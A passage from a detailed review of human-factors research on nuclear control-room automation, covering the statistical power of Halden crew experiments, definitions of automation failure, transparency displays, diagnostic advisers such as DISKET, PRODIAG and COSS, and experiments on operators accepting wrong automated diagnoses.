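The last of the five objections is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. A simple calculation shows how large a difference they could have revealed. Suppose each crew does the same work at a low and at a high degree of automation, and the experimenter records how much slower it is with high automation. Let *d* be the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from crew to crew. For an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of crews needed is about

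*n* = (2.8/*d*)² + 2.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The 2 is a correction for small samples. With eight crews, *d* has to be about 1.15. If the differences had a standard deviation of 60 seconds, an invented but plausible figure, eight crews would give an 80% chance of detecting a delay of about 70 seconds. They would miss a delay of 30 seconds about three times in four, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require 34 crews. Adding conditions between the lowest and highest degrees of automation barely changes these numbers.

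Studies of this kind often use eight crews. An American study of control-room staffing with operators from the Loviisa plant in Finland also had eight. But finding no effect with eight crews rules out only a large effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning rightly objected to calculating a study's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect, from its own results. This calculation mostly restates the significance test, and *The Abuse of Effect Sizes* describes the practice as widely considered a fallacy, following a 2001 warning by the statisticians Hoenig and Heisey. The formula above avoids the problem because it starts from a delay that would matter and takes only the number of crews from the experiment.

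They also conceded that statistical power may have been low, and they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. With the larger dataset they reported a power of 0.94, and the effects on response time and task performance were far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). This is their best reply, and Endsley did not address it. It makes a large penalty less likely. But power is always calculated for an assumed effect size. Adding scenarios with the same crews also only makes each crew's average more precise, and provides little evidence about whether other crews would react the same way.

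Loft suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data favour "no effect" over a specified effect, whereas a conventional test can only fail to find an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the result would depend on what the analyst believed beforehand. It would, but the analyst has to state those beliefs. In this dispute, each side could state its own and see whether the data bring their views closer together.

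Endsley also objected that every scenario contained a stuck relief valve, so after the first one the crews were probably expecting another. A larger sample would not solve this problem. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution was far from obvious even to crews expecting the fault. Some crews discovered the block valve, others tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning had also randomised the order of the conditions, so that expectation would not systematically favour any one degree of automation. This protects the comparison from bias, but a crew that half expects a fault is still in a different position from one that has had no trouble for years.

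### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement about the valve led to a wider one about how to define automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers use definitions that are either too narrow or too broad. On a narrow definition, automation fails only when it suddenly stops working or gives bad output for no apparent reason, which is what happens in most laboratory experiments. On a broad one, anything unexpected that automation does is a failure, so the term excludes almost nothing. They reviewed three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition and proposed a classification.

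An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic failure arises from the way the automation depends on other things. A sensor may supply wrong data, two automatic systems may work against each other, or the automation may do what its designers intended in conditions they did not plan for. In a human-automation interaction breakdown, the design does not suit the people using it, for instance because the automation changes mode without their noticing. A separate group covers slips and misconceptions by people and organisations, such as switching the automation off by accident or training operators badly.

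The stuck valve at Halden counts as a systemic failure under this scheme. So does the closing of the isolation condenser's valves at Fukushima, which shut on a loss of power, as designed. Roth, one of fifteen commentators invited by the journal, used the Fukushima accidents to extend the scheme. She described "race" conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two events comes first, and noted that similar units hit by the same disaster ended up in different states as a result. She also proposed a class of failures caused by designers' lack of foresight, and Skraaning and Jamieson accepted it.

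van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*, looked at the matter from the operator's side. An engineer may insist that a sensor is not part of the automation, but an operator who loses the automation's help because of that sensor will regard it as an automation failure. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading. A person who saw that reading, which indicated a stall throughout a normal take-off and climb, would have concluded that the sensor was broken. The software had no knowledge of flying with which to draw that conclusion. By the same reasoning, an operator who knows how pressure normally behaves after a trip can catch a procedure system working from a frozen gauge, provided that the gauge readings are on the screen.

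Endsley's criticism was harsher. She argued that the scheme mixed causes with effects and that several of its classes blamed operators for problems designers had created. Her main objection was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that a classification does not have to be a causal model, and that they had attributed most of the human slips to things like poor usability, training and workload. They accepted that evidence of different responses was missing. Halden researchers are now running experiments on how operators respond to systemic failures.

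The most important complaint is that there is no evidence on whether crews handle a stuck valve and a wrong software result in the same way, a question that choosing a definition cannot settle. If they do, the 2020 experiment is a fair test of the trade-off and the objection about the valve no longer holds. If they do not, Wickens and colleagues are right that the experiment tested something else.

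Endsley also cited accidents, classifying 58% of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's review as involving lost awareness or people out of the loop. This is good evidence that experienced professionals have these problems outside the laboratory, but it is weak evidence for the trade-off, because a list of accidents omits flights on which crews recovered from a failure and does not show how the same crews would have done with less automation.

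Her reading of the other experiments in complex settings is more convincing. Jamieson and Skraaning had cited them as evidence against the trade-off, but Endsley pointed out that the results of three leaned towards it without reaching significance (p = 0.07, 0.14 and 0.16), and that two had only six participants or three per condition. Together, these three small studies are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But Endsley chose which results to list after seeing them, and only one of the three studies, with 20 air traffic controllers, tested experienced people doing their usual kind of work.

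Other commentators doubted that the field needed an agreed definition. Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), thought that a label such as "automation failure" or "human performance challenge" could steer an investigation towards the equipment or the operator and away from the organisation that failed to test them together. She would give one case several labels, so that everyone responsible for part of the problem has to deal with it. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, also wanted to place failures within a larger system of people and machines. Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how well the display conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed.

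For experimenters, the most useful result of the exchange was that none of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual practice of having automation fail suddenly and without explanation. Two of the commentators, Kanaan and Donmez, had reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and classified 93 failures under the new scheme. Only two studies used a systemic failure. Researchers therefore know very little about the kind of failure that misled crews in some of the best-documented accidents.

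### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use both kinds of failure. In one scenario, a stuck relief valve would stop the procedure system, as at Halden. In another, a frozen sensor would lead the software to mark a step "satisfied" when it was not. Each crew would work with both low and high automation, and the experimenters would measure ordinary performance and the response to each failure. They would also ask the crew for the current values of important measurements before the crew had noticed anything wrong. If more automation makes crews perform worse only with the frozen sensor, both sides were partly right.

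The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on the smallest delay that matters. Engineers can set this figure by calculating how long a plant can lose water through an open relief valve before the crew has fewer options. Without it, supporters of the trade-off can always object that an experiment was too small, and sceptics that the remaining effect is trivial.

Surprise is the hardest thing to arrange. Loft noted that people often miss the first failure of an automated aid and catch the later ones. A crew can be surprised only once, so the experimenter has to compare different crews, which takes many more of them. Each group needs about 2(2.8/*d*)² + 1 crews, where *d* is now the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation among crews. For a *d* of 0.8, which is usually considered large, each group needs 26 crews. With three operators to a crew, the two groups would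 need 156 licensed operators, compared with 24 at Halden.

A single laboratory is unlikely to recruit so many crews. Utilities might manage it, because their crews regularly return to training simulators and an instructor could add one software fault to an existing exercise. The NRC already has a database of licensed operators' performance in training scenarios. However, crews at the same plant would tell one another about the fault, so each plant could probably supply only a few crews that did not expect it.

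### Novices in place of operators

Researchers could recruit far more people if some questions could be studied without licensed operators. The NRC has tested this at its Human Performance Test Facility, a research programme that grew out of a 2012 project to buy a low-cost simulator. Watkins and colleagues explain that much of the research behind the NRC's human-factors guidance comes from fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in a nuclear setting. The Halden experiments used licensed operators, while studies in the scientific literature used novices doing tasks unrelated to reactors. The facility was meant to fill the gap by giving novices, and later former operators, simplified versions of real control-room work.

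The programme began with three large experiments on how to use novices in a field that depends on experts. In a fourth, formerly licensed operators did similar work on a full-scope simulator, and the NRC's researchers believe it further validated the earlier findings. This makes the facility's novices more credible than most, at least for the basic tasks in those experiments, such as checking an instrument, detecting a change or operating a control.

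Real crews can reach a good outcome by many routes, which makes their runs hard to compare. A former operator on the research team therefore played the supervisor and led every participant through the work in much the same way. But this also removed much of what protects a real plant, because participants did not choose the procedure, argue about a diagnosis or have a colleague who might notice a wrong reading. The simplification is harmless in a test of which display is easier to read, but it is a serious limitation in a test of whether a crew will catch a mistake by its software.

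The facility's later automation experiments give another reason to be careful with results from students. Participants' trust, measured before they started work, predicted how they used and judged the automation. Students' trust in machines comes mostly from everyday ones such as phones and cars, while operators' trust also comes from years at a particular plant, including times when its equipment misled someone. If this trust influences how people check an aid, results from students could be wrong in either direction.

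At Halden, some crews thought of the block valve and others did not. Thinking of it depends on knowledge of the plant that a few hours of training can't supply, and telling students about the valve would have given away the answer. Xing and Hughes Green, who discussed nuclear regulation in the 2024 exchange, shared the concern that results from simple laboratory tasks generally do not predict how people handle automation in complex process control. Hughes Green also worked on the test facility, so Hughes Green's concern does not reflect hostility to research with novices.

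Novices are more useful for narrowing down what to test. With 45 students, the number in the NRC's comparison of consent and exception, each working under two conditions, researchers could reliably detect an effect as small as about *d* = 0.43. They could test a dozen ways of displaying a step's result on students and keep the two that best helped them notice a wrong result. Former operators could then try those two on the same simulator. The comparison of consent and exception would be a good place to start, since the software in it already makes two mistakes. The researchers would only need to record how many of these mistakes the former operators and the students each accept under each arrangement.

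## The Halden experiments on showing operators what automation does

A designer can show operators more of what the automation is doing without changing how much of their work is automated. If this works, the crew keeps the automation's speed and accuracy and still notices when it goes wrong. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on the idea and called it a potential "free lunch". Only one of the 17 came from the nuclear field, and about half were military.

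### Why it should help to see the automation

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, define automation transparency as making the responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects of automation directly observable on the operators' displays. Designers expect operators to understand such automation better, trust it more appropriately and rely on it more effectively.

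An interlock, a device that blocks an action when it would be dangerous, shows why. Suppose an interlock keeps a valve shut between the reactor and a low-pressure cooling system until the reactor's pressure has fallen below 30 bar. The pressure falls to 20 bar, but the interlock's sensor is stuck at 60 bar. The operator tries to open the valve and nothing happens. With an ordinary display, the operator can't tell whether the cause is the valve, its motor, its power supply or the interlock. If the display shows that the interlock is blocking the valve because of a reading of 60 bar, the operator can check another gauge and see that the sensor is wrong. The crew at Fukushima had no such message when the isolation condenser's valves closed.

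The extra information also takes time to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that it could raise or lower workload, because the operator has more to take in but less to work out. The net effect probably depends on the display.

### Two experiments on interlocks, controllers and similar devices

Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope simulators. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automatic devices that each act on a small part of the plant. These devices were interlocks, controllers, protections, switching programs, and limitations, which keep operating values within preset bounds. They concluded that both experiments appear to validate the benefits of transparency for this kind of automation.

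*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (2002) probably describes the same two experiments. Halden ran one experiment in its human-centred automation programme in 2000 and another in 2001, and the designs match. Licensed operators dealt with two types of malfunction in the automation. One display showed explicitly, in graphics and words, what the automation was doing, while the other gave only implicit information from which operators had to infer it. The researchers measured how effectively the operators and the automation performed together.

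The first experiment showed no clear effect of the display but revealed specific changes it needed, and the second showed a clear effect. If the 2019 summary covers these same experiments, the evidence is less uniform than the summary suggests, although the later analysis may have found benefits on other measures. It also seems that a transparent display helps only if it is well designed, and that Halden's designers needed two attempts to produce one that helped.

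Still, this is some of the most relevant evidence on oversight in a nuclear control room, because the automation itself malfunctioned and licensed operators had to notice. Wickens and colleagues found that the Halden procedure experiment had no such malfunction.

### An agent that starts up the plant

In the third experiment, the automation carried out procedures and took control of the plant. The researchers presented it as an agent, meaning software with its own goals and tasks, and gave it dedicated displays. The benefits found in the first two experiments did not reappear.

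Jamieson described what seem to be these displays in a 2011 talk, and Johnsen (2011) reproduced the slides in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*. Jamieson distinguished two ways of designing for automation. Designers can think of it as a machine, in which case the problem is that it is opaque and they have to make it visible, or as a member of the team, in which case the problem is that it is isolated and they have to let operators direct it.

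The agent, called Plant Automation, started up a reactor and brought it to 50% power. An overview display used circles to show the agent's status and planned activities, with details of the current step and any alarms. A second display was divided into sectors, one for each part of the start-up procedure. If something went wrong, for example with the steam that seals the turbine, the agent paused and held the plant in its current state until an operator had dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

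Operators liked the design, saying it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, and the displays increased their trust in the automation. But overall task performance was no different, and detection got worse. Operators also wanted more control over the agent and found its strategy unclear when it was on hold, which is a serious weakness because that was when they had to take over.

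More trust together with worse detection would be expected if the displays made operators complacent. However, the slides do not report how often operators checked the plant for themselves, so the evidence for complacency is only suggestive.

It is not entirely clear what the researchers compared. The slides refer to conditions with and without "PA", which could mean the agent itself. If so, the automation rather than the displays would have worsened detection, which would support the routine-failure trade-off. But Jamieson and Skraaning later listed transparency among the things the experiment varied and described automation as high throughout. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) also cites the 2019 paper for a Halden experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main work. The researchers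 therefore probably compared conditions with and without the agent's displays.

### The link with the 2009 study

That citation also dates the experiment to 2009. It was almost certainly the same study that looked for crews that had fallen out of the loop, because in both accounts the automation takes the plant from a cold start to 50% power.

The findings that high automation did not push crews out of the loop and that transparency did not help them come from the same data, so anything unusual about these crews or scenarios would affect both. The first finding may also partly explain the second. If crews rarely lost track of the plant, a display meant to keep them informed had little to improve.

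### Why the third experiment came out differently

The displays may have given the crews too much to read. In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning. A control-room crew has to find that extra time while also watching the plant, which could explain why detection suffered.

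Where the information appears may also matter. An interlock belongs to one valve, so a designer can show its status beside the valve's symbol, where the operator is already looking. An agent that works all over the plant has no obvious place on the plant displays, and at Halden it had a display of its own. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the effects of transparency varied with how far designers had integrated the information into the main displays. A separate screen for the agent could draw attention away from the plant, as the procedure screen seems to have done for Qing's students.

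The operators were also new to automation that actively controlled a whole plant. They had worked with interlocks and controllers throughout their careers, so a display only had to show what a particular device was doing at that moment. They first had to learn what the agent could do and how it would respond to problems. More practice might have made the displays more useful.

Low statistical power is hard to rule out as an explanation. The 2009 experiment varied several things besides transparency, and the added variation between runs could have hidden a moderate benefit. However, low power does not explain why detection got worse, unless that was a chance result.

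The best explanation probably combines the first two. A separate display that takes time to read would leave operators better informed about the agent but less attentive to the plant, which fits the results for trust and detection. But the third experiment differed from the first two in its automation, its displays and the operators' familiarity with both, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. A direct test would use the same agent twice, once with its own screen and once with its current actions marked on the ordinary plant displays.

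### Inner workings, or purpose and effect

Engineers use the word "transparency" in two opposite senses. In human factors, it usually means that the operator can see into the automation. In fields such as remote control of robots, it means that the operator can see through the automation and work on the task as if nothing lay in between. Skraaning and colleagues give a car's electronic stability control as a success for the second approach, because it corrects a skid silently and drivers would gain little from a display about it.

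Their example of its failure is the Boeing 737 MAX and its software for pushing the nose down. Boeing assumed that the software would run reliably in the background, so it left the software out of the flight manual. Early in the design, the company considered a light to warn of software failure, but later merged it with the warning for a related system. The pilots in both accidents fought a system they did not know how to interpret.

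A designer who wants operators to see into the automation still has to decide what they should see. The display could show how the automation works inside, or it could show what the automation is for and what effect it is having on the plant. The controller for a steam generator's feedwater valve illustrates the difference. Suppose it uses only the water level and sets the valve by the rule

valve opening = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t*,

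where *e* is the target level minus the measured level, and *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ are constants that the engineers have chosen. The first term reacts to the present error. The second adds up past errors, and it keeps the valve open when the level is exactly on target. At steady power, 500 kilograms of steam leave the generator each second, the same amount of feedwater enters, and the valve is 60% open.

Now a tube breaks, and reactor water leaks in at 25 kilograms a second. The controller gradually closes the valve to 57%, feedwater falls to 475 kilograms a second, and the level returns to its target. A display of the inner workings shows an error of zero, a first term of zero and a second term that has fallen from 60 to 57. These values are correct, but few operators would infer anything from them. A display of purpose and effect shows that the controller is holding the level steady by feeding 475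 kilograms a second while 500 leave as steam. The other 25 must be coming from somewhere else, so an operator who sees this has reason to suspect a leak.

The second display also helps if the level sensor freezes at the target level. Suppose the steam flow then rises to 520 kilograms a second. The error stays at zero, so the controller does not move the valve, and the display of its inner workings shows nothing wrong. The second display shows 20 kilograms a second more leaving than entering, with no change in level, which is impossible. However, flow meters are not exact, and their errors could hide a much smaller leak or mismatch.

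Operators usually find it more useful to know a system's purpose and effect than its inner workings. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* makes a similar distinction for pilots, who do not need to know the engineering details but must know how the system gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are. The distinction is imperfect because the source of a controller's information is part of its inner workings, and operators need to know which sensor to doubt. An engineer who has to find out why a controller oscillates also needs the terms of the equation.

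Skraaning and colleagues suggested a compromise they call a translucent box, which gives operators a useful but limited view of the automation. They took the idea from research on explaining the outputs of neural networks. They found no established method for designing such a display. The leading framework for full transparency, developed in American military research, has three levels: what the software is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. The evidence for this framework was inconsistent. Adding levels sometimes improved performance and trust, but mostly had little or no effect on workload and situation awareness. They concluded that designers cannot replace realistic tests with people.

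### Failures of the interface

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Randall Mumaw uses examples from aviation to argue that many "automation failures" are really failures of the interface. In these examples, flight crews had an incomplete or incorrect understanding of what the automation was doing because the interface did not show it. His list of what an interface should address applies easily to the feedwater controller.

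| What the interface should address | Example for the feedwater controller |
|---|---|
| The automation's state | The controller is in automatic mode |
| Its current target | Hold the level at 50% |
| Limits on reaching the target | The valve can supply no more than about 830 kilograms a second |
| Whether it is nearing an operational boundary | The level is close to the point at which the reactor trips |
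| Whether its data are valid | One level sensor disagrees with the others |
| Whether the result is operationally reasonable | Feedwater flow is well below steam flow, but the level is steady |
| How to intervene | Switch to manual and set the valve by hand |

The fifth and sixth items are the most useful for catching a frozen sensor, but they are easy to leave out because they are about the plant, not the controller's logic.

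Mumaw's argument is useful because it gives designers something to fix, the interface. A crew that cannot tell what the automation is doing faces much the same problem whether the software has crashed or is correctly carrying out a bad instruction. But the interface is only one place to fix the problem. Skraaning and colleagues ask whether the Boeing software might have been safe, even while hidden, if it had compared several sensors before acting. Calling the accidents interface failures could draw attention away from that remedy.

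Mumaw and the Halden researchers disagree partly about labels. Skraaning's (2024) classification of what can go wrong, in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, includes automation whose goals, activities or effects are unsuitably hidden from operators. Mumaw would also redesign a display that hid this information, but would give the problem a different name.

The third Halden experiment is harder to reconcile with Mumaw's view, because its displays showed the agent's state, goal and next steps, and the crews performed no better. He could reply that the displays didn't show operators well enough how to intervene, since they did not understand the agent's strategy when it stopped. His own proposal for the cockpit is also simpler. He designed a supplementary display that shows graphically what the automatic flight system is doing now and will do next. It is a separate display,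 like the agent's at Halden, so a fair comparison of the two would help to show whether separation or complexity hurts performance.

The list is also harder to apply to a control room than to a cockpit. Seven items for each of 200 automatic devices would make 1,400 pieces of information, far more than a crew could follow. A designer would have to hide most of them until something looked wrong, such as a mismatch between feedwater and steam flow. The crew would then rely on another piece of software to select what to show, and would need a way to notice when that software failed.

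## Diagnostic advisers built on rules and plant models

A diagnostic adviser compares readings from across a system, identifies one or more possible faults, and may recommend a procedure. For example, a display may show more steam leaving a steam generator than feedwater entering it, but the crew has to infer that a tube is leaking. A diagnostic adviser makes that inference for them.

Engineers have built diagnostic advisers for nuclear plants since the 1980s, mostly of two kinds. A rule-based adviser matches symptoms to faults using rules written by experts. A model-based adviser uses the physics of the plant to calculate what the readings should be, then checks whether the actual readings differ. An engineer can trace the steps from reading to diagnosis in either kind, which is much harder with a neural network trained on examples.

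### One leak, two methods

The chemical and volume control system of a pressurised water reactor continuously draws off some of the reactor's water through a pipe called the letdown line, cleans it and pumps it back. Suppose 5 kilograms a second normally flow down this line, past one meter near its start and a second meter just before a filter. A crack between the meters now lets 0.5 kilograms a second escape. The second meter drops to 4.5, the level in the tank that collects the water starts to fall, and the air in the pipe room gets more humid. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

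A rule-based adviser might contain the rule "if the second flow reading and the tank level are both falling, suspect a letdown leak, with certainty 0.6". Another rule might point to the same leak from the humidity, with certainty 0.5. A common formula for combining two rules that support the same fault is

combined certainty = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*),

which here gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. *Early fault detection and diagnosis for nuclear power plants* (1987) describes an adviser of this type at Halden, with rules about alarm patterns and changes in important measurements. Its designers arranged the possible faults in a hierarchy so that the program did not have to search through all of them. With certainty factors, it could also pursue several possibilities when some data were missing.

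The figure of 0.8 is not a probability calculated from records of past leaks. The Japanese developers of one such adviser, DISKET, often had to set certainty factors by judgement, and found it hard to keep the rules consistent as their number grew. The formula also treats the two rules as independent evidence, so the certainty would rise to 0.8 even if both relied on the same faulty sensor. A rule-based adviser is also little help with a fault that its rules don't cover.

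A model-based adviser can start from the fact that, in steady operation, as much water must leave a sound pipe as enters it. Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, express this as a residual,

*r* = flow in − flow out,

which should be zero. Here it is 0.5. If each meter is accurate to within 0.05 kilograms a second, measurement error can account for 0.1 at most, so something is wrong.

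The adviser then has to trace the imbalance to a component. *PRODIAG*, a program from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, works in three steps, according to its developers' summary. It first works out from the trends whether mass, momentum or energy is out of balance. It then looks up which types of component could cause that imbalance, and finally uses the plant's piping diagram to find components of those types in the right place. In the example, mass is being lost, and the diagram shows which pipes and valves lie between the two meters. Only the diagram is specific to the plant, so engineers don't have to anticipate each fault.

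However, a second meter that reads 0.5 too low would produce exactly the same residual. The pressure drop across the filter can distinguish the two cases, because it rises roughly with the square of the flow. If the drop is normally 1 bar, a real fall in flow from 5 to 4.5 reduces it to about 0.81 bar. If it stays at 1 bar, the flow through the filter hasn't changed and the meter is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues use a pressure relation of this kind, fitted to plant data. They also calculate readings for "virtual sensors" in places without an instrument, but they check for leaks only with physical flow meters, because a flow calculated on the assumption that no water is lost can't reveal a leak.

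The precision of a diagnosis depends on which sensors are installed. Argonne National Laboratory's *Diagnosis of fast-acting faults* reports a test of PRO-AID, the successor to PRODIAG, on 20 simulated faults in a chemical and volume control system. The program identified a failed flow-control valve when there was a pressure sensor between the valve and the filter after it. Without that sensor, it highlighted a larger part of the loop. This answer was still correct, but a highlighted region could distract an operator.

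Designers can combine rules and plant models. Bye and Ness (1993), in *Early fault detection and on-line diagnosis in real-time environments*, used a model to detect the first departure from normal and rules to diagnose it. They found that starting the diagnosis this early made it much simpler.

These programs can be fast and accurate. In blind tests on a full-scale training simulator, PRODIAG correctly identified 95% of faults within 40 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues applied their method to data from a working plant and found faults in two feedwater heaters just after a start-up, which the plant's operator later confirmed. *A real-time expert system for nuclear power plant failure diagnosis* reports that an adviser called DIAREX diagnosed simulated failures quickly enough to be useful to operators. All three results concern the programs' own performance. A crew might still ignore a correct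 diagnosis, misunderstand it, or reach it just as quickly without help.

### DISKET and the control-group evaluation

In the spring of 1991, researchers at Halden had nuclear plant operators diagnose disturbances on a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor, with and without DISKET, a program developed by the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. The operators made better diagnoses with DISKET, according to *Effects on operators' problem solving behaviour* (Endestad, Holmstroem and Volden, 1992).

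Operators with DISKET also followed a direct and narrow search strategy, while those without it searched in a "much broader and less focused" way, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. A narrow search is efficient when the adviser has named the right fault, which may be part of the reason the diagnoses improved. It is a weakness if the adviser is wrong or there is a second fault elsewhere, because a broad search sometimes finds evidence that nobody was looking for.

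A few years later, Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee built an adviser for a simulated nuclear plant, which they described in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (1994). They thought its effect was impossible to predict. It would give operators more information about causes and consequences, but it might leave them with nothing to do except follow advice, or overload them with one more system to understand and check. They compared a group that used the adviser with a control group in a model of a normally equipped control room.

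The adviser helped when several failures together caused the malfunction, and also when the operators had not practised the malfunction in training. An operator who recognises a familiar fault has little need of advice, so advice helps most when operators are least able to tell whether it is right. A plant that tests an adviser only on standard training scenarios could therefore underestimate both its value and its dangers.

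*Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* compared operators' usual method of diagnosis with one that included an adviser. The adviser quickly suggested likely procedures, which made diagnosis easier and reduced errors.

### Idaho's Computerized Operator Support System

Idaho National Laboratory's Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) combines fault diagnosis by PRO-AID with advice on what to do. When PRO-AID detects a fault, the display highlights the suspect pipes and components in yellow-green, describes the problem, and opens a computer-based procedure that shows live plant readings in its steps. Earlier versions could also operate equipment, but the designers left this out of the tests with crews because they doubted it was feasible under the regulations.

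*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes two studies with licensed crews from one American plant. In 2016, two three-person crews dealt with a failed temperature controller that shut off the letdown line, using a copy of their existing control board, a board with digital displays, and one with COSS. The researchers had prepared the diagnosis in advance. The operators liked having plant readings in the procedure and wanted more help with diagnosis, but did not want the system to act without their permission. They also wanted to see how PRO-AID worked so that they could check its conclusions.

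In 2017, PRO-AID ran live with a third crew. One scenario was a small leak in the letdown line at full power. The program detected a fault within 18 seconds, while the plant's alarms took 26 minutes to go off. However, it could only narrow the location to a stretch of the line and couldn't distinguish a break from a blockage, probably because either would reduce the flow downstream. COSS recommended the procedure for loss of letdown, which the crew could use to isolate the line and keep the plant running. In a second scenario, a seal on a reactor coolant pump leaked too little to set off any alarm. PRO-AID traced the fault to the seal within seconds, and the operators confirmed it from the pump's pressures within two minutes.

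The crew also tried a simpler version for the turbine, which marked a faulty component and described the mismatch but left the operators to find the root cause. It could detect faults in only four scenarios chosen in advance. The operators preferred a trend graph of the mismatch to text alone. The system sometimes replaced a reading it classified as false with its own estimate and displayed a message reporting the change. This is risky because an operator who checks the diagnosis against the display may be reading the adviser's own estimate, so the original reading should stay on the screen beside it.

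The difference between 18 seconds and 26 minutes is impressive, but it compares the program with the alarms, not with a crew. An attentive operator might have noticed the reduced letdown flow well before the first alarm. Because the two studies had only nine operators, Ulrich and colleagues relied on comments instead of performance scores. They concluded that COSS helps operators respond to faults. The studies do show that operators found it useful, and in the seal scenario the crew dealt with a leak that no alarm would have revealed.

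None of the scenarios they describe contained a wrong diagnosis, but operators in both years saw the danger. In 2016 they said that a procedure display at the control board tended to draw their attention from everything else. The 2017 crew worried that highlighted components could direct them to the wrong information, and suggested that in the leak scenario the system should point to the reduced letdown flow instead. Endestad and colleagues had observed much the same narrowing of attention with DISKET. Ulrich and colleagues answered that operators can dismiss a warning, and can quickly judge whether it is valid because the mark appears among the related instruments. How well this works depends on what operators notice when they look at those instruments.

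### What people do with a wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Valves leaked or stuck, and sensors failed. Readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which readings each student had checked.

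In the first experiment, 56 students worked in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and handled faults without help. A second received a diagnosis from an adviser, a third received a diagnosis and a list of actions, and for the fourth the adviser also carried out the actions once the student confirmed. The researchers told the students that the adviser was not perfect and that they should check it. The adviser then diagnosed 18 faults correctly, and students who had its help got nearly all of them right, compared with about 91% in the unaided group.

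The next diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students with an adviser followed it: six in the group that received only a diagnosis, seven in the group with a list of actions, and five in the group with the most automation. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the adviser. But they had spent no more time on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error had slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the eleven had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

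The second experiment tested this with 88 students and the most automated version. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the student had just seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, five had checked everything, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three of the four said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as the adviser's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence and accepted the diagnosis anyway. This makes commission errors hard to prevent by requiring checks, because a log can record that an operator opened the right display but not whether the operator read it properly.

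The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the adviser. Half of them saw it fail once at the start of the session, and the wrong diagnosis at the end came after either five or 20 correct ones.

| Correct diagnoses before the final one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing a failure reduced the errors from nine in 44 to two in 44. In the groups with the longer session, students who had seen a failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the adviser gradually recovered, but they kept checking. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

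Manzey and colleagues suggest exposing operators to failures of an adviser during training. This seems sensible and cheap, since plants already have simulators, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. One more error among the students who had seen a failure would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The experiment also lasted only a few hours, so it cannot show whether operators would still be careful a year after seeing a failure in training.

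### Instructions, accountability and crews

Telling people to be careful seems less effective than letting them see a failure. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) trained people on a simulated industrial process and varied the instructions to make them feel more or less engaged and accountable. After several routine faults, the diagnostic aid failed just as a new fault occurred. People became significantly worse at diagnosing and managing the fault, and the instructions made comparatively little difference.

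Earlier results on accountability were more encouraging. Linda Skitka and her colleagues reported in 2000 that students doing simulated flight tasks made fewer errors with an automated aid if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The studies used different tasks and ways of making people accountable, so their results do not directly contradict each other. An instruction to feel responsible is also weaker than having to explain a decision to someone afterwards. Licensed operators already answer for what they do, so reminding them would probably help little. Asking them to state which readings support a diagnosis before they act on it might help more.

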